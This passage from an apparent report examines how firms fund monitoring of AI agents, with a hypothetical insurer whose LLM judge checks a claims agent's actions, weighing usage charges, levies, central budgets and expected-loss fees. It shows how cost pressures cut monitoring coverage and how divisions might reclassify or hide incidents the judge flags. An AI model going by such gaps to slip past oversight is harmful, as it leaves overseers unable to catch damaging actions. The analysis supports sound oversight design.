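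The most important log, MailItemsAccessed, took much longer to arrive. In October 2023, Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist as saying that the longer storage period was in place but that this log would not come until September 2024. A Microsoft notice to administrators gave mid-September 2024 as the expected end of the rollout, 14 months after the announcement. Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that the company did not make all logging free for business customers. Microsoft kept some features, such as longer storage, for premium licences.

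### Dropping logs to save money

Surveys suggest that many firms cut their logs because of the cost. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* describes a survey by Dynatrace, which sells log software, of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering and combining them. Many also limited how long they kept the rest.

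AI is one reason for the pressure. Dynatrace's *State of Log Management in 2026* reports that AI increased the volume of data from monitored systems by 93% in a year. The average respondent's organisation spent an estimated $2.5 million a year managing logs, and 67% of respondents thought their current tools cost more than they were worth.

Other vendors report similar behaviour. In research by Imply, firms kept logs for a shorter time, moved them to cheaper storage or filtered out valuable ones before storing them. Respondents said this slowed investigations and made important evidence more likely to be missing after a security incident, DataCenterNews reported. Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), sponsored by the software company Elastic, found that 96% of more than 500 IT leaders were trying to spend less on observability, the tools for seeing what software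 is doing, and that 67% regularly had problems with unexpected costs.

These companies all want customers to replace an expensive product with theirs, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. Sumo Logic, also a vendor, nevertheless found in its *2026 Security operations insights* (2026) that only 35% of respondents named cost pressure as a reason to update their security and cloud tools, compared with 56% who named the complexity of their applications and 54% who named compliance. But a firm can keep its existing tools and still save money by sending them fewer logs.

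None of the surveys shows how many attacks the missing logs would have revealed, and many of those logs may have been useless. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports that the security company CardinalOps examined hundreds of systems in use that collect logs and search them for attacks. The logs were enough to detect more than 90% of the attack techniques on a standard list, but the systems had working rules for only 21%. On average, 13% of the existing rules could never raise an alert because of faults such as missing data fields.

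For many firms, then, writing and repairing rules might improve security more than storing more logs. The State Department had both the log and a rule that used it. Even logs that no rule uses can help investigators afterwards, and the Commerce Department lacked such logs.

### Who pays for security

Recent surveys of security budgets tend to cover their size rather than who holds them, and good figures for 2025 and 2026 on how many firms bill business units for security are hard to find. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security vendor DNSFilter in which 74.5% of respondents had a larger security budget than a year earlier. When asked where their next security dollar would go, 40.3% chose AI security and governance, ahead of cloud security at 25.5%. Like Microsoft's earlier survey, this one doesn't show whether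 central departments later pass the cost on to the units that use AI.

Business units often create the risk. Where employees used AI tools for work, 36.8% of respondents said employees could connect a tool to company systems and tell IT afterwards, and 6.5% said employees didn't have to tell IT at all. DNSFilter's chief executive, Ken Carnesi, complained that "someone who doesn't own the risk" often makes such decisions. If the security department pays for both the monitoring and the clean-up, a unit has little financial reason to be careful about what it connects.

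Larger budgets also don't guarantee monitoring. In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents couldn't say that someone actively monitored every security tool they had.

A different team may pay for logs than for other security tools. Help Net Security notes that the log budget often belongs to a team outside security that has spending targets to meet. When that team stores less to save money, the security team loses evidence. In an undated vendor survey described in APMdigest's *Dealing with Incidents Is Tough Enough*, 83% of engineers who run software systems reported disputes inside their company over access to log data and its cost. The insurer could have the same problem if its IT department paid for the claims agent's logs and the compliance department needed them.

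### Central and dispersed control

Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas studied 504 US universities and colleges over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer security breaches than those that left those decisions to individual units, according to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), which does not give the size of the difference. The link was stronger at universities with a wide mix of systems and vendors, and at public and research-intensive ones.

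The researchers' explanation is that a single unit can seldom afford a security specialist, while a central office can hire one and share the person's time among units. A central office can also warn every unit about a weakness found in one. This argument applies well to AI monitoring because maintaining a judge takes skilled staff. If ten of the insurer's divisions each maintained their own judge at $15,000 a month, upkeep would cost $150,000 a month. One team could probably maintain a shared judge for much less, even with separate rules for each division.

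Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, found a similar pattern in a matched sample of 456 US companies. Companies that concentrated their IT professionals had a lower risk of a data breach, and the link was stronger in companies with more physical IT assets. A greater variety of applications was associated with a higher risk.

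Neither study assigned central control at random. Well-run organisations might be more likely both to centralise IT and to avoid breaches. The results could also understate the benefit if central teams detect and report breaches that scattered teams miss.

The studies also measure who makes security decisions or where security staff work, rather than whose budget pays. A university could make all its security decisions centrally and still bill each department for security. The studies therefore support giving a central team authority over monitoring, but they are only indirect evidence for funding it centrally. Central funding was not enough to protect monitoring at the two banks.

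Under a university-wide policy, Indiana University made one of the first complete inventories of department-run servers at a large research university. EDUCAUSE Review reports that identifying the servers was enough to cut the number outside the university's secure data centres by 33%. That is a drop in servers rather than attacks, but it suggests that a central team can reduce risk just by finding out what departments have. A firm could start the same way, by listing all its AI agents and the checks on each one.

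Central control of IT is already common at universities. In EDUCAUSE Review's *IT Centralization Patterns and CIO Reporting*, 66.2% of 340 institutions had centralised at least three quarters of their IT.

### Evidence in favour of charging

It is hard to find well-documented cases in which billing business units for security either improved it or clearly made it worse. Firms rarely publish their internal charges, and when a charge works well, there is no incident to investigate. The lack of success stories is therefore weak evidence against charging.

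Some of the security evidence is encouraging. The State Department chose a more expensive licence than most other victims had and used it well. It also had a lot to lose, since the hackers were reading the emails of officials preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The model predicts that such an organisation will pay for monitoring.

Charging units for their logs can also discourage waste. SANS Institute's *Agentic SOC Without the Black Box* (2026), a brief that promotes Elastic's software, reports that 34% of survey respondents sent all their available data to their security log system. The resulting costs tended to grow faster than the data's value to investigators. Mohammed (2026), in *Focused vs Dump-Everything Ingestion for GCP and Kubernetes SIEM Pipelines*, notes that collecting every log can also give analysts more work by adding irrelevant events. A unit that had to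 pay for its logs could save money and make real attacks easier to spot by removing the irrelevant ones.

Whether this happens probably depends on who chooses the logs. A unit that knows which logs matter and would suffer from a missed attack is likely to choose well. A team that only has to meet a spending target may drop the largest logs, and MailItemsAccessed was a very large one.

### Where the parallel fails

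A customer who declines a vendor's premium licence saves the full price, but a firm that skips an internal check saves only what that check would have added to its costs. If the insurer's platform team charges the home division two cents per check, and 1.2 cents of that covers salaries and other fixed costs, skipping 500,000 checks saves the division $10,000 but saves the insurer only $4,000. An internal charge can therefore make monitoring look more expensive than it is.

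Unlike Microsoft's customers, head office can also set the charge at zero, or require the division to use the judge whatever it costs. Microsoft lowered the price of the logs only after more than a year of talks with CISA.

The cost of a judge also rises with every action. If the insurer's agent took ten times as many actions, the bill for the strong judge would rise from $100,000 to $1 million a month. Microsoft sells licences like State's by the user, so the price stays the same however many emails each person opens. Log costs are more like a judge's, since APMdigest describes them as rising in proportion to data volume, so the log surveys are a better guide than the licence case to how firms will treat a judge. A firm may also review a licence only when the contract ends, while an engineer can lower a judge's sampling rate on any day.

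Another difference is that Gordon and Loeb assume a firm can't affect how often attackers try to break in, while the home division has more control over its agent. It could stop the agent from looking up the same policy five times for one claim, which would reduce the number of checks without reducing safety. A charge of two cents per check gives the division a reason to do this, but it also saves the division two cents when it skips the check on a payment.

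## Choosing between a usage charge, a fixed levy and a central budget

The home division can save two cents by skipping a check only because the insurer bills it for each one, which is a usage charge. The insurer could instead collect a fixed levy, which stays the same every month however many actions the division checks, or pay for monitoring from a central budget at head office. Each scheme can lead to too little monitoring, but in a different way.

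### Charging for each check

To bill by use, the platform team has to record which division's agent triggered each check, multiply the number of checks by a price and move the money between accounts. Many firms do this kind of work as part of FinOps, a practice in which engineers, finance staff and business units jointly manage cloud and AI spending. In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), 98% of 1,192 respondents managed AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier.

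The first step is to make costs visible. According to *Invoicing & Chargeback*, a guide from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group, every FinOps programme needs showback (reporting costs to each unit), while chargeback (billing units for those costs) depends on the firm's accounting policy and may not justify the extra work. For example, cloud invoices usually arrive 3 to 12 days after the end of the month, so accountants may have to bill units on estimates and correct them later. To show each unit its costs, engineers label each resource with the unit responsible for it. Each call to a judge should carry the label of the agent it checks, because its tokens could otherwise easily appear under the platform team that runs the judge.

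The firm must next decide what to charge for each check. Hirshleifer (1956), in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, analysed what one part of a firm should charge another. As Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) summarises the result, the firm does best with the market price or, if there is no market, the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. A division buys checks as long as the next one is worth more to it than the price. When the price equals the marginal cost, the division therefore buys the number the firm wants, which includes every check worth more than it costs to supply.

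The insurer's two-cent charge included 1.2 cents of salaries and other fixed costs, so the marginal cost was 0.8 cents. Suppose a check prevents 1.5 cents of losses that the home division would otherwise bear. The insurer should want this check, but the division would skip it at two cents. The division would buy it at 0.8 cents, but the platform team would then need another way to pay its fixed costs.

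A price above the direct marginal cost can still be reasonable if it stands in for costs that are hard to observe. The accounting scholar Zimmerman gave this in 1979 as one reason firms allocate shared costs to their units. *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (Cohen and Loeb, 1987) lists delays, worse service and future expansion as examples of such costs. At the insurer, one division's extra checks might raise alerts that hold up another division's cases in a shared review queue. If the delay cost 1.2 cents per check, two cents would be the right price.

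### How managers respond to usage charges

Ross, Vitale and Beath (1997), in *The Untapped Potential of IT Chargeback*, studied ten large US firms that billed their business units for computing. All 22 of the bill recipients they interviewed had taken steps to reduce their charges. Many of these steps saved the firm money, such as fixing inefficient software, deleting duplicate data, moving work to quieter hours and buying fewer computers.

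The units did this even though the sums were fairly small. IT made up between 2% and 11% of their expenses, and only about half of that came from the central department. The recipients also said their efforts did not significantly affect how the firm judged their performance. A manager billed for monitoring might therefore reduce it even if doing so has no effect on any bonus. This is a reason to worry more about usage charges than the earlier model implies, though the evidence comes from 1990s interviews about ordinary computing.

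The charges had less effect on bigger decisions. According to the published version of *The Untapped Potential of IT Chargeback*, respondents at only four of the ten firms thought chargeback had significantly influenced IT investment. At those four, the central IT department and the business units used the bills to start discussions with each other.

Prices can also encourage units to choose cheaper methods. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS) pays the US military's staff and suppliers, and charges other parts of the Department of Defense for this work. In fiscal 2001 it charged $17.88 to process an ordinary commercial invoice and $8.54 for an electronic one, according to *Challenges in Defense Working Capital Fund Pricing* (Keating, Gates and colleagues, 2003), a study by the research organisation RAND. Only about 5% of these invoices were electronic that year. But a later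 RAND study, *Defense Working Capital Fund Pricing in the Defense Finance and Accounting Service* (Keating, Pint and colleagues, 2015), concluded that lower prices had helped DFAS move customers to cheaper methods. The insurer could similarly charge less per check for agents that keep short, well-organised records, because the judge would have less to read.

### When a usage charge fails

Some of the steps Ross and colleagues recorded reduced a unit's bill without saving the firm anything. One firm added an infrastructure charge to every desktop computer that units bought through the central IT department, but exempted laboratory equipment. Many people then called their desktop computers laboratory equipment.

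*When Internal Transfer Prices and Costs Differ* (Camm and Shulman, 1993) describes a more expensive distortion in the US Air Force. When an F-16 develops an electronic fault, mechanics remove the suspect part, which may turn out to be fine. Either the air base or a central repair depot can test the part first to avoid an unnecessary repair, much as a reviewer at the insurer clears a false alarm.

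The Air Force had begun to charge the commands that flew the aircraft for depot work. For the most critical parts, the depot's price was almost three times the direct cost of repair because it included a share of overhead. The depot also charged the same price whether it repaired a part or only tested it, although testing alone cost about a third as much. Other budgets paid for the staff and most of the equipment needed to test parts on base. Testing on base therefore looked cheaper to the flying commands, but its variable cost to the Air Force was almost five times as high as at the depot.

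The home division could make the same mistake if it avoided the two-cent charge by asking claims handlers to review more payments themselves. A handler's review costs $6, but the division has already budgeted for the handlers' salaries and might treat their time as free.

Units may also have little control over what they pay for. tianpan.co's *Who Pays for the Tokens?* (2026), a post about billing for internal AI platforms, gives "charge people for what they can change" as the first rule of chargeback. If the platform team finds a way to reuse text and every unit's bill drops by 40%, the units did nothing to earn the saving. With monitoring, the platform team chooses the judge and how much it reads. The home division can't make a check cheaper, so the easiest way to reduce its bill may be to check less.

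Units may also suspect that the central team passes on whatever it spends. DFAS customers raised this concern after the agency switched to hourly billing for accounting in 1999, since it could recover higher costs by billing more hours. Keating and colleagues compared the agency's spending before and after the switch and found no significant evidence that the new system had raised costs.

A usage charge is probably failing if the number of checks falls but the number of actions doesn't. Suppose the home division's agent used to take a million actions a month, all of them checked. If actions and checks both fall to 700,000, the division may have stopped the agent from repeating work. If only the checks fall, the division is skipping them. Another warning sign is an agent doing the same work under a new label, such as "pilot project", that exempts it from the charge.

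### A fixed levy

To set a levy, head office estimates the year's monitoring cost and divides it among the units by headcount, revenue, past use or some other measure. One manufacturer studied by Ross and colleagues billed each unit monthly for one-twelfth of that unit's estimated annual IT cost. An IT manager there called the units' monthly comparison of their use with their budget "a worthless activity" and wanted them to stop it.

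The levy doesn't change with the number of checks, so the home division would decide whether to check each action based only on its share of the possible loss and the trouble that false alarms cause.

A fixed levy works best for costs that don't rise with use. Keating and colleagues found that few if any of the costs of the Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS) changed with its workload in the short run. At its Kansas City office, monthly accounting work and spending both varied considerably, but with no apparent link between them. A customer that withdrew work could therefore cut its own bill without saving the Department of Defense any money. They favoured a flat annual fee for military payroll, because processing one more soldier's pay probably cost DFAS almost nothing and a flat fee wouldn't lead the Army to recruit more soldiers.

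At the insurer, the $15,000 a month for the judge's upkeep is this kind of cost. The judge's computing cost, by contrast, rises with every action, and a levy gives the division no reason to limit it unless head office recalculates the levy each year. Even then the incentive is small. If six divisions share the cost equally and one orders $60,000 of extra checks, its own levy rises by $10,000 and the other five pay the rest.

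Zimmerman had a second explanation for cost allocation that applies to levies. A manager may spend some of the division's money on perks, such as expensive offices, and head office may not be able to tell how much. A fixed allocation acts as a lump-sum tax, which leaves the manager less to spend on perks. Cohen and Loeb report two objections. The manager may leave for a better job, and the size of the tax need not depend on the cost of any shared service. A levy could also weaken monitoring, because the manager decides what to cut. The head of the home division could keep the expensive offices and take claims handlers off reviewing alerts.

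### How opting out can unravel a levy

Suppose six of the insurer's divisions equally split the fixed cost of a monitoring service, $600,000 a year, so each pays $100,000. One division values the service at only $90,000. If the insurer lets it leave, the other five have to pay $120,000 each. A second division, which values the service at $110,000, was willing to pay the original levy but now leaves too. The table continues the example with invented values for the remaining four.

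| Divisions still paying | Levy for each | What the next division to leave thinks the service is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 5 | $120,000 | $110,000 |
| 4 | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 | $600,000 | $400,000 |

The service ends even though the six divisions together valued it at $1.17 million, almost twice its cost. Its value to the insurer could be much higher. If the first division bears a fifth of the losses that monitoring prevents, a service worth $90,000 to that division is worth $450,000 to the firm.

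Divisions keep leaving because the total cost is fixed, so each departure raises the levy for those that remain. If each departure reduced the cost by $100,000, the levy would stay at $100,000 and only the first division would leave. Monitoring costs would usually fall between these two cases, since upkeep is mostly fixed and computing isn't.

Ross and colleagues warn that an IT department can enter a "death spiral" of rising costs and falling use if it doesn't understand its costs or plan how to reduce them when demand drops. They don't describe a firm whose units left one after another. But the manufacturer with the fixed monthly bills outsourced its central infrastructure unit soon after the study, even though comparisons with outside providers had suggested that the unit's costs were reasonable. A manager in one of the business units explained, "We got tired of paying for something we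 didn't understand."

Making the levy compulsory prevents the spiral, and units may not mind much. Managers in the study didn't think it unfair that they had to use the central IT department, and said they preferred not to be responsible for infrastructure decisions. But head office loses a useful warning, because a division unhappy with a poor judge can no longer leave.

If the levy is voluntary, head office should worry when the amount per division rises but the total cost doesn't, which suggests that divisions are opting out. The equivalent sign under a compulsory levy is a growing number of requests for exemptions. Some of these may be justified, because a division whose agent only looks up policies would subsidise the home division if both paid the same levy.

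### A central budget

With a central budget, head office pays for monitoring and the units receive at most a showback report. OpenAI's promise to absorb the cost of monitoring its internal research is similar.

A central budget is the best choice when most of the harm falls outside the unit that runs the agent. A division that bears almost none of the loss would refuse even a cheap check if it had to pay for it. Central funding also avoids the work of calculating bills, which can be difficult even for an experienced organisation. DFAS has billed other parts of the military for decades, but it couldn't provide a breakdown of its costs by customer for the 2015 RAND study. *Defense Management* (2019), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, found that DFAS and two other defence agencies had not given their largest customers transparent pricing.

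The usual objection is that people overuse what is free. Suppose one in a million of the agent's policy lookups is harmful and would cost the insurer $10,000. The strong judge catches 80% of harmful lookups and costs $0.10 per check, so checking a million lookups would cost $100,000 and prevent an average of $8,000 in losses. The home division bears a fifth of those losses, so it would still ask for the checks, because they would save it $1,600 and it would pay nothing for them.

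This assumes that a central team also handles the alerts. If the home division handled false alarms itself, at a cost of $8 each, it would stop wanting the checks once more than one lookup in 5,000 triggered a false alarm. Overuse is therefore most likely when head office pays for the reviewers as well as the judge.

The US Army had a similar problem until April 1992, when its units still got free replacements for repairable items, such as engines, from a central supply system. According to GAO's *Army Inventory* (1994), units had little reason to repair broken items or send them back, so broken items piled up while the central system bought more of the same. After units had to pay, their orders fell from $8.3 billion in fiscal 1991 to $3.7 billion in fiscal 1993, and the system's purchases fell by about 75%.

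The charge was one of several reasons for the drop. The Army was shrinking, Congress had limited purchases, and many units still had extra stock from the Gulf War. GAO didn't estimate how much of the drop the charge caused.

The charge also caused a new kind of waste. It included a surcharge of about 19% of an item's purchase price, so units often found it cheaper to repair items themselves, even when the central system had a surplus. In nine months, Fort Hood in Texas spent $735,250 repairing 39 engines for one type of vehicle while the central system had 45 surplus engines. GAO recommended offering more surplus items for less than local repair would cost. This follows Hirshleifer's rule, because supplying an engine that nobody else needs costs the Army very little.

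Cohen and Loeb also give a theoretical argument against free services. In their model, head office doesn't know in advance how much profit each division can make from a shared input, and it never sees how hard the managers work. They prove that the firm can earn more by allocating the input's cost than by supplying it free, because the charge signals that the input is scarce and encourages managers to work harder. However, the model assumes that the input's benefit shows up in each division's own profit, which is often untrue of monitoring.

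### Why central budgets lead to rationing

Monitoring that is free to units can also end in too few checks. Demand grows as units run more agents, and if the central budget stays the same, the central team has to ration checks. TD Bank's flat budget led to too little monitoring for money laundering.

Suppose head office gives the platform team $100,000 a month, enough to run the strong judge on a million actions. Then other divisions start to use agents, and the total rises to four million actions, so the budget covers only a quarter of them. If the team samples at random, the judge will catch an average of 10 of the home division's 50 harmful actions instead of 40.

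The result depends a lot on how the team rations checks. If the team checked payments first, the judge could still catch all 40. To do that, the team needs to know which actions are risky, and divisions that pay nothing have a reason to exaggerate their own risks.

A usage charge avoids this problem because funding grows with the number of checks. The 2015 RAND study lists this as an advantage for DFAS, which can meet higher demand without asking Congress for more money and can keep working during automatic budget cuts.

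Setting a larger central budget in advance is difficult too. Morley reports that engineers rarely request enough money for a tenfold increase in AI use, while finance departments can see the total bill but can't tell how much of it is waste. One response is to cap usage, as Walmart did when it limited how many tokens employees could use on its internal AI agent after use of its coding platform had "really skyrocketed", according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. Morley argues that such a quota works only if finance and engineering set it together. The same is probably true of monitoring, where a cap on tokens also limits coverage or how much the judge reads.

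Falling coverage under a steady budget is a sign of rationing. So is a constant number of alerts when the number of actions is growing, as it was at U.S. Bank. A sign of overuse is spending that rises mainly because of checks that almost never find anything.

### Charging part of the cost

The earlier formula suggests a mixed scheme in which the division's share of the cost equals its share of the losses. The home division bears a fifth of the losses, so it would pay two cents of the strong judge's ten-cent price, and head office would pay the other eight. The division would then make the right decisions for the insurer. It would choose the strong judge for its ordinary claims, as calculated earlier, and refuse it on a low-risk lookup, where paying two cents for the check would save the division only 0.16 cents.

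The division's share should apply only to costs that rise with use. Keating and Gates (1999) made a similar proposal for DFAS in *Defense Working Capital Fund Pricing Policies*. Customers would cover its fixed costs through "open-the-door" payments and then pay only the incremental cost of each unit of work. The 2015 study argued that a return to full central funding would be an overreaction, and suggested funding the fixed costs directly or offering quantity discounts. It also recommended pilot projects because the effects of such a change were uncertain.

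At the insurer, head office would pay the $17,000 a month for logs and upkeep and $80,000 of the judge's computing, and the home division would pay the remaining $20,000. Head office should also cover 80% of the cost of false alarms, for example by crediting the division for its claims handlers' time. If the division paid for them alone, it would still want too high a threshold.

The loss share is hard to know. The insurer could trace which budgets paid for past incidents, but it may have had only a few, and small errors that nobody traced would be missing. The home division's manager also has a reason to argue for a low figure, because it would reduce the bill.

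A rough estimate of the division's loss share may be good enough. With the numbers used here, charging the division 20% of the cost leads to the right choices as long as its true loss share is between about 9% and 50%. If the true share is below 9%, the division would switch from the strong judge to the cheap one for its ordinary claims. If it is above 50%, the division would ask for the cheap judge on low-risk lookups, where each check costs one cent and prevents only 0.4 cents of losses.

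More seriously, the loss share can differ between types of harm. Suppose the home division bears half the loss when the agent overpays a claim but only 5% when the agent wrongly refuses one. With a 20% cost share, the division would turn down any check on refusals that prevents less than $4 of losses per dollar spent, but ask for checks on payments that prevent as little as 40 cents. The insurer could set a separate cost share for each type of action, but that would make the bills harder to understand.

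No study has compared these schemes for AI monitoring, so the table relies on the model and on evidence from ordinary computing and the military.

| Scheme | When it suits | Main way it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage charge at full marginal cost | The unit bears most of the loss and can reduce wasteful actions | The unit skips useful checks or avoids the charge at greater cost to the firm | Checks fall but actions don't |
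| Fixed levy | Most of the cost is fixed and every unit has to take part | Units opt out and the rest pay more | The levy per unit rises but the total cost doesn't |
| Central budget | Most of the loss falls outside the unit, and the budget can grow with the number of actions | Units ask for too much, or the central team rations checks | Spending rises on checks that find almost nothing, or coverage falls |
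| Partial charge, with fixed costs paid centrally | The unit bears a moderate share of the loss that the firm can roughly estimate | One cost share covers harms with very different loss shares | The unit checks its own risks closely and other people's hardly at all |

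## Charging units for risk instead of for monitoring

A partial charge works only if head office knows roughly what share of the losses the home division bears. The insurer could avoid this problem by leaving the division to pay for its own checks and also charging it a fee for the losses those checks are likely to miss. Better monitoring would lower this expected-loss fee.

### How an expected-loss fee works

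The fee for each action is the average loss that gets past the checks. In the earlier notation, where p × L is the expected loss before any checks and q is the judge's recall, the fee is

p × (1 − q) × L

The division also pays for the judge. The table uses the earlier figures for a million actions a month, with an expected loss of $0.50 per action. Recall is 80% for the strong judge and 40% for the cheap one.

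| Monthly cost to the home division | Strong judge | Cheap judge | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for expected losses that get through | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of the judge | $100,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $200,000 | $310,000 | $500,000 |

The division would choose the strong judge, as the insurer would. Skipping a check would still save it ten cents but would add an average of 40 cents to the fee.

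The fee also gives the division a reason to set the threshold sensibly. Each percentage point of recall lost adds $5,000 a month to the fee. If a higher threshold saved $18,000 a month in false alarms but lowered recall by three points, the fee would rise by $15,000, and both the division and the insurer should want the change. A four-point drop would raise the fee by $20,000, which is more than the saving, so neither should want it.

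Unlike a usage charge, the fee also rewards the division for making the agent safer. If claims staff rewrote the agent's instructions and halved the number of harmful actions, the fee with the strong judge would fall from $100,000 to $50,000.

Head office has to avoid charging the division twice for the same loss. The division already bears a fifth of the losses. If it also paid the full fee, each dollar of missed losses would cost it $1.20, and it would want checks that prevent as little as 83 cents of losses per dollar spent. Head office could either reimburse the division for its actual losses, much as an insurer would, or charge only 80% of the fee.

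Another advantage of reimbursement is that the division pays this month for a lawsuit that might arrive after its manager has left. The fee can also account for harm to customers that would never appear in any of the insurer's budgets.

### Estimating the fee

The division shouldn't estimate its own fee, because it would gain from a low estimate. Someone outside the division should estimate the rate of harm and the judge's recall, preferably using test cases the division hasn't seen.

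Head office's estimate of the average loss can be quite inaccurate without changing which judge the division chooses. The division would pick the strong judge over the cheap one as long as head office put the expected loss before checks above $0.225 per action, which is less than half the true figure. It would switch to the judge with 90% recall that costs $0.50 per check, which the insurer shouldn't want, only if head office put the expected loss above $4. But a large overestimate could also persuade the division to give up an agent that was worth running.

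Mistakes about recall are more dangerous. If head office believed the cheap judge caught more than 62% of harmful actions, rather than 40%, the division would pay less with the cheap judge than with the strong one. An error of that size is plausible, given how much the 61% recall of Mohammadi's reply-only judge overstated its ability.

Measuring the rate of harm can also be expensive. If one action in 20,000 is harmful, reviewers who examined random actions at $6 each would spend an average of $120,000 to find one. If all the harmful actions were among the agent's 50,000 payments, reviewers could examine only payments and spend an average of $6,000 per harmful action found. The firm might then be able to afford an occasional audit, but not a monthly one.

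The insurer would have the most trouble pricing rare disasters. Suppose one action in 20 million causes a loss of $10 million. This adds $0.50 to the expected loss per action, as much as all the ordinary harmful actions combined. But at a million actions a month, the disaster happens only once every 20 months on average, and a year has about a 55% chance of passing without one. A fee based on the division's record for a year without a disaster would be half what it should be.

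Banks have this problem on a larger scale. *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* (Sands, Liao and Ma, 2016) examined 3,250 publicly disclosed bank losses from causes such as fraud, fines and failed systems. The largest 250 accounted for 85% of the money lost. Few banks had suffered more than one large fraud or rogue trader, so a bank's own history was a poor guide to its next such loss. A penalty against another bank in the same market appeared to be a better predictor. The insurer could likewise learn more from accidents at other firms with claims agents than from its own short record.

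### Penalties for detected incidents

If head office skipped these estimates and charged the division for each harmful action the judge catches, the division would have a reason to check less. Detections are easy to count, but at $2,000 each, checking everything with the strong judge would add $80,000 a month to the division's costs, because the judge catches 40 harmful actions, while checking nothing would bring no penalty.

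The table shows the effect on a division that pays for its judge and bears a fifth of the losses, assuming nobody else finds the actions its judge misses.

| Monthly cost to the home division | Strong judge | Cheap judge | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the judge | $100,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Its share of missed losses | $20,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Total without a penalty | $120,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
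| Penalty | $80,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total with the penalty | $200,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |

Without the penalty, the division would at least buy the cheap judge. With it, the division would rather have no judge.

Paying for the judge centrally wouldn't solve this. Catching a harmful action saves the division $2,000, a fifth of the $10,000 loss, but the penalty takes away the same amount. The division would therefore gain nothing even from a free judge, and the cost of handling false alarms would make it want the judge switched off.

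The penalty does give the division a reason to make its agent safer. Missed actions may also come to light in other ways, such as through complaints. If complaints revealed half of them and head office charged $2,000 for each of those too, the cheap judge would again be the division's cheapest option, at $140,000 compared with $150,000 for no judge, but the division would still not want the strong judge.

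A better penalty would apply only to harmful actions that the division missed and someone else found. If others found half of the missed actions, a penalty of $20,000 for each one found would cost the division the same on average as the expected-loss fee. But the division would then have a reason to keep complaints away from head office, or to argue that an incident wasn't serious enough to count.

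### What employers do when claims raise their premiums

Workers' compensation insurance provides evidence on both effects of such a penalty. In many places, an employer's premium depends on its past claims, an arrangement called experience rating. It is supposed to make employers prevent injuries, but they can also save money if fewer injured workers file claims.

*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by California's rating bureau, compared employers that had just become subject to experience rating with similar employers that had not. In the first year, claims relative to payroll fell by 17% more at the newly rated employers, and a difference persisted throughout the three years studied. Among employers already in the system, those whose rating went from better than average to worse than average later had a larger drop in claims than the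 others, and the gap reached 8% by the third year.

Zhang and colleagues treat these drops as signs of greater safety, but they measured claims rather than injuries. Claims would also fall if employers persuaded injured workers not to file them.

The financial reason to do so can be strong. Neuhauser (2012) describes a small employer for which one $3,700 claim raises premiums by $12,000 over three years. The employer would save $8,300 if it could pay the claim itself and keep the injury off its record. Neuhauser nevertheless concluded that the lower claims reflect safer workplaces rather than less reporting, and estimated that extending experience rating to more small employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%.

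Evidence from Ontario is less reassuring. Tompa (2012) found that employers whose premiums depended more heavily on claims had fewer claims involving time off work but more claims with no time off. These differences appeared to cancel out, leaving no link between how heavily premiums depended on claims and the total number of claims. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016), these employers also had more denied claims, and more claims that reopened after the employer's financial responsibility had ended. *The Impact of Workers' Compensation Experience Rating on Employer Appeals Activity* found more appeals against compensation decisions among experience-rated employers, although the total number of appeals was small.

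These patterns suggest that some employers tried to reduce their recorded claims as well as improve safety. The home division could similarly record a wrongful payment as a minor error or delay an investigation until the next budget year.

The timing of the reward also matters. Ontario adjusted premiums at the end of each year, sometimes by a lot, while British Columbia adjusted them gradually over several years. The Institute for Work & Health compared about 13,000 employers in Ontario with 6,600 in British Columbia and found that claims fell more and faster in Ontario, but that the drops lasted longer in British Columbia. A gradual adjustment gives an employer less to gain from hiding one bad year, though it delays the reward for spending on safety.

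In a survey of 699 injured workers in British Columbia, the Institute for Work & Health (2021) estimated that employers discouraged claims in 3.7% to 13% of cases, and thought the lower end more likely. About 41% of the employers that workers accused of this offered a bonus for an accident-free workplace, compared with 6% of the others. This doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the pressure, but a bonus for a month without AI incidents could plausibly discourage reporting in a similar way.

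Most missing claims had other causes. Among workers who had lost at least two days of work, 54% didn't claim. They most often said they didn't know they could claim or how to, or that it wasn't worth the time. Only 14% of them mentioned pressure or fear of getting into trouble, including pressure from colleagues who might lose a bonus. So the number of recorded incidents can be a poor measure of harm even without any penalty.

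Newfoundland and Labrador has a promising way to limit suppression. The province gives financial incentives for prompt medical reports, which often arrive before the worker's own claim. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims*, this is thought to discourage employers from interfering, since the authorities already know about the injury. The insurer could similarly send the judge's alerts and customers' complaints directly to a central team, before the home division can reclassify them.

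The home division may find it easier to hide harm than an employer would. An injured worker knows about the injury, but an overpaid customer has little reason to complain, and a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses may not realise the mistake.

### Yale's carbon charge

The best evidence that internal charges can change behaviour comes from a randomised trial at Yale University, which Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty described in *Nature* in 2017. From December 2015 to May 2016, Yale charged some of its buildings $40 for each ton of carbon dioxide from their energy use, according to the Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*.

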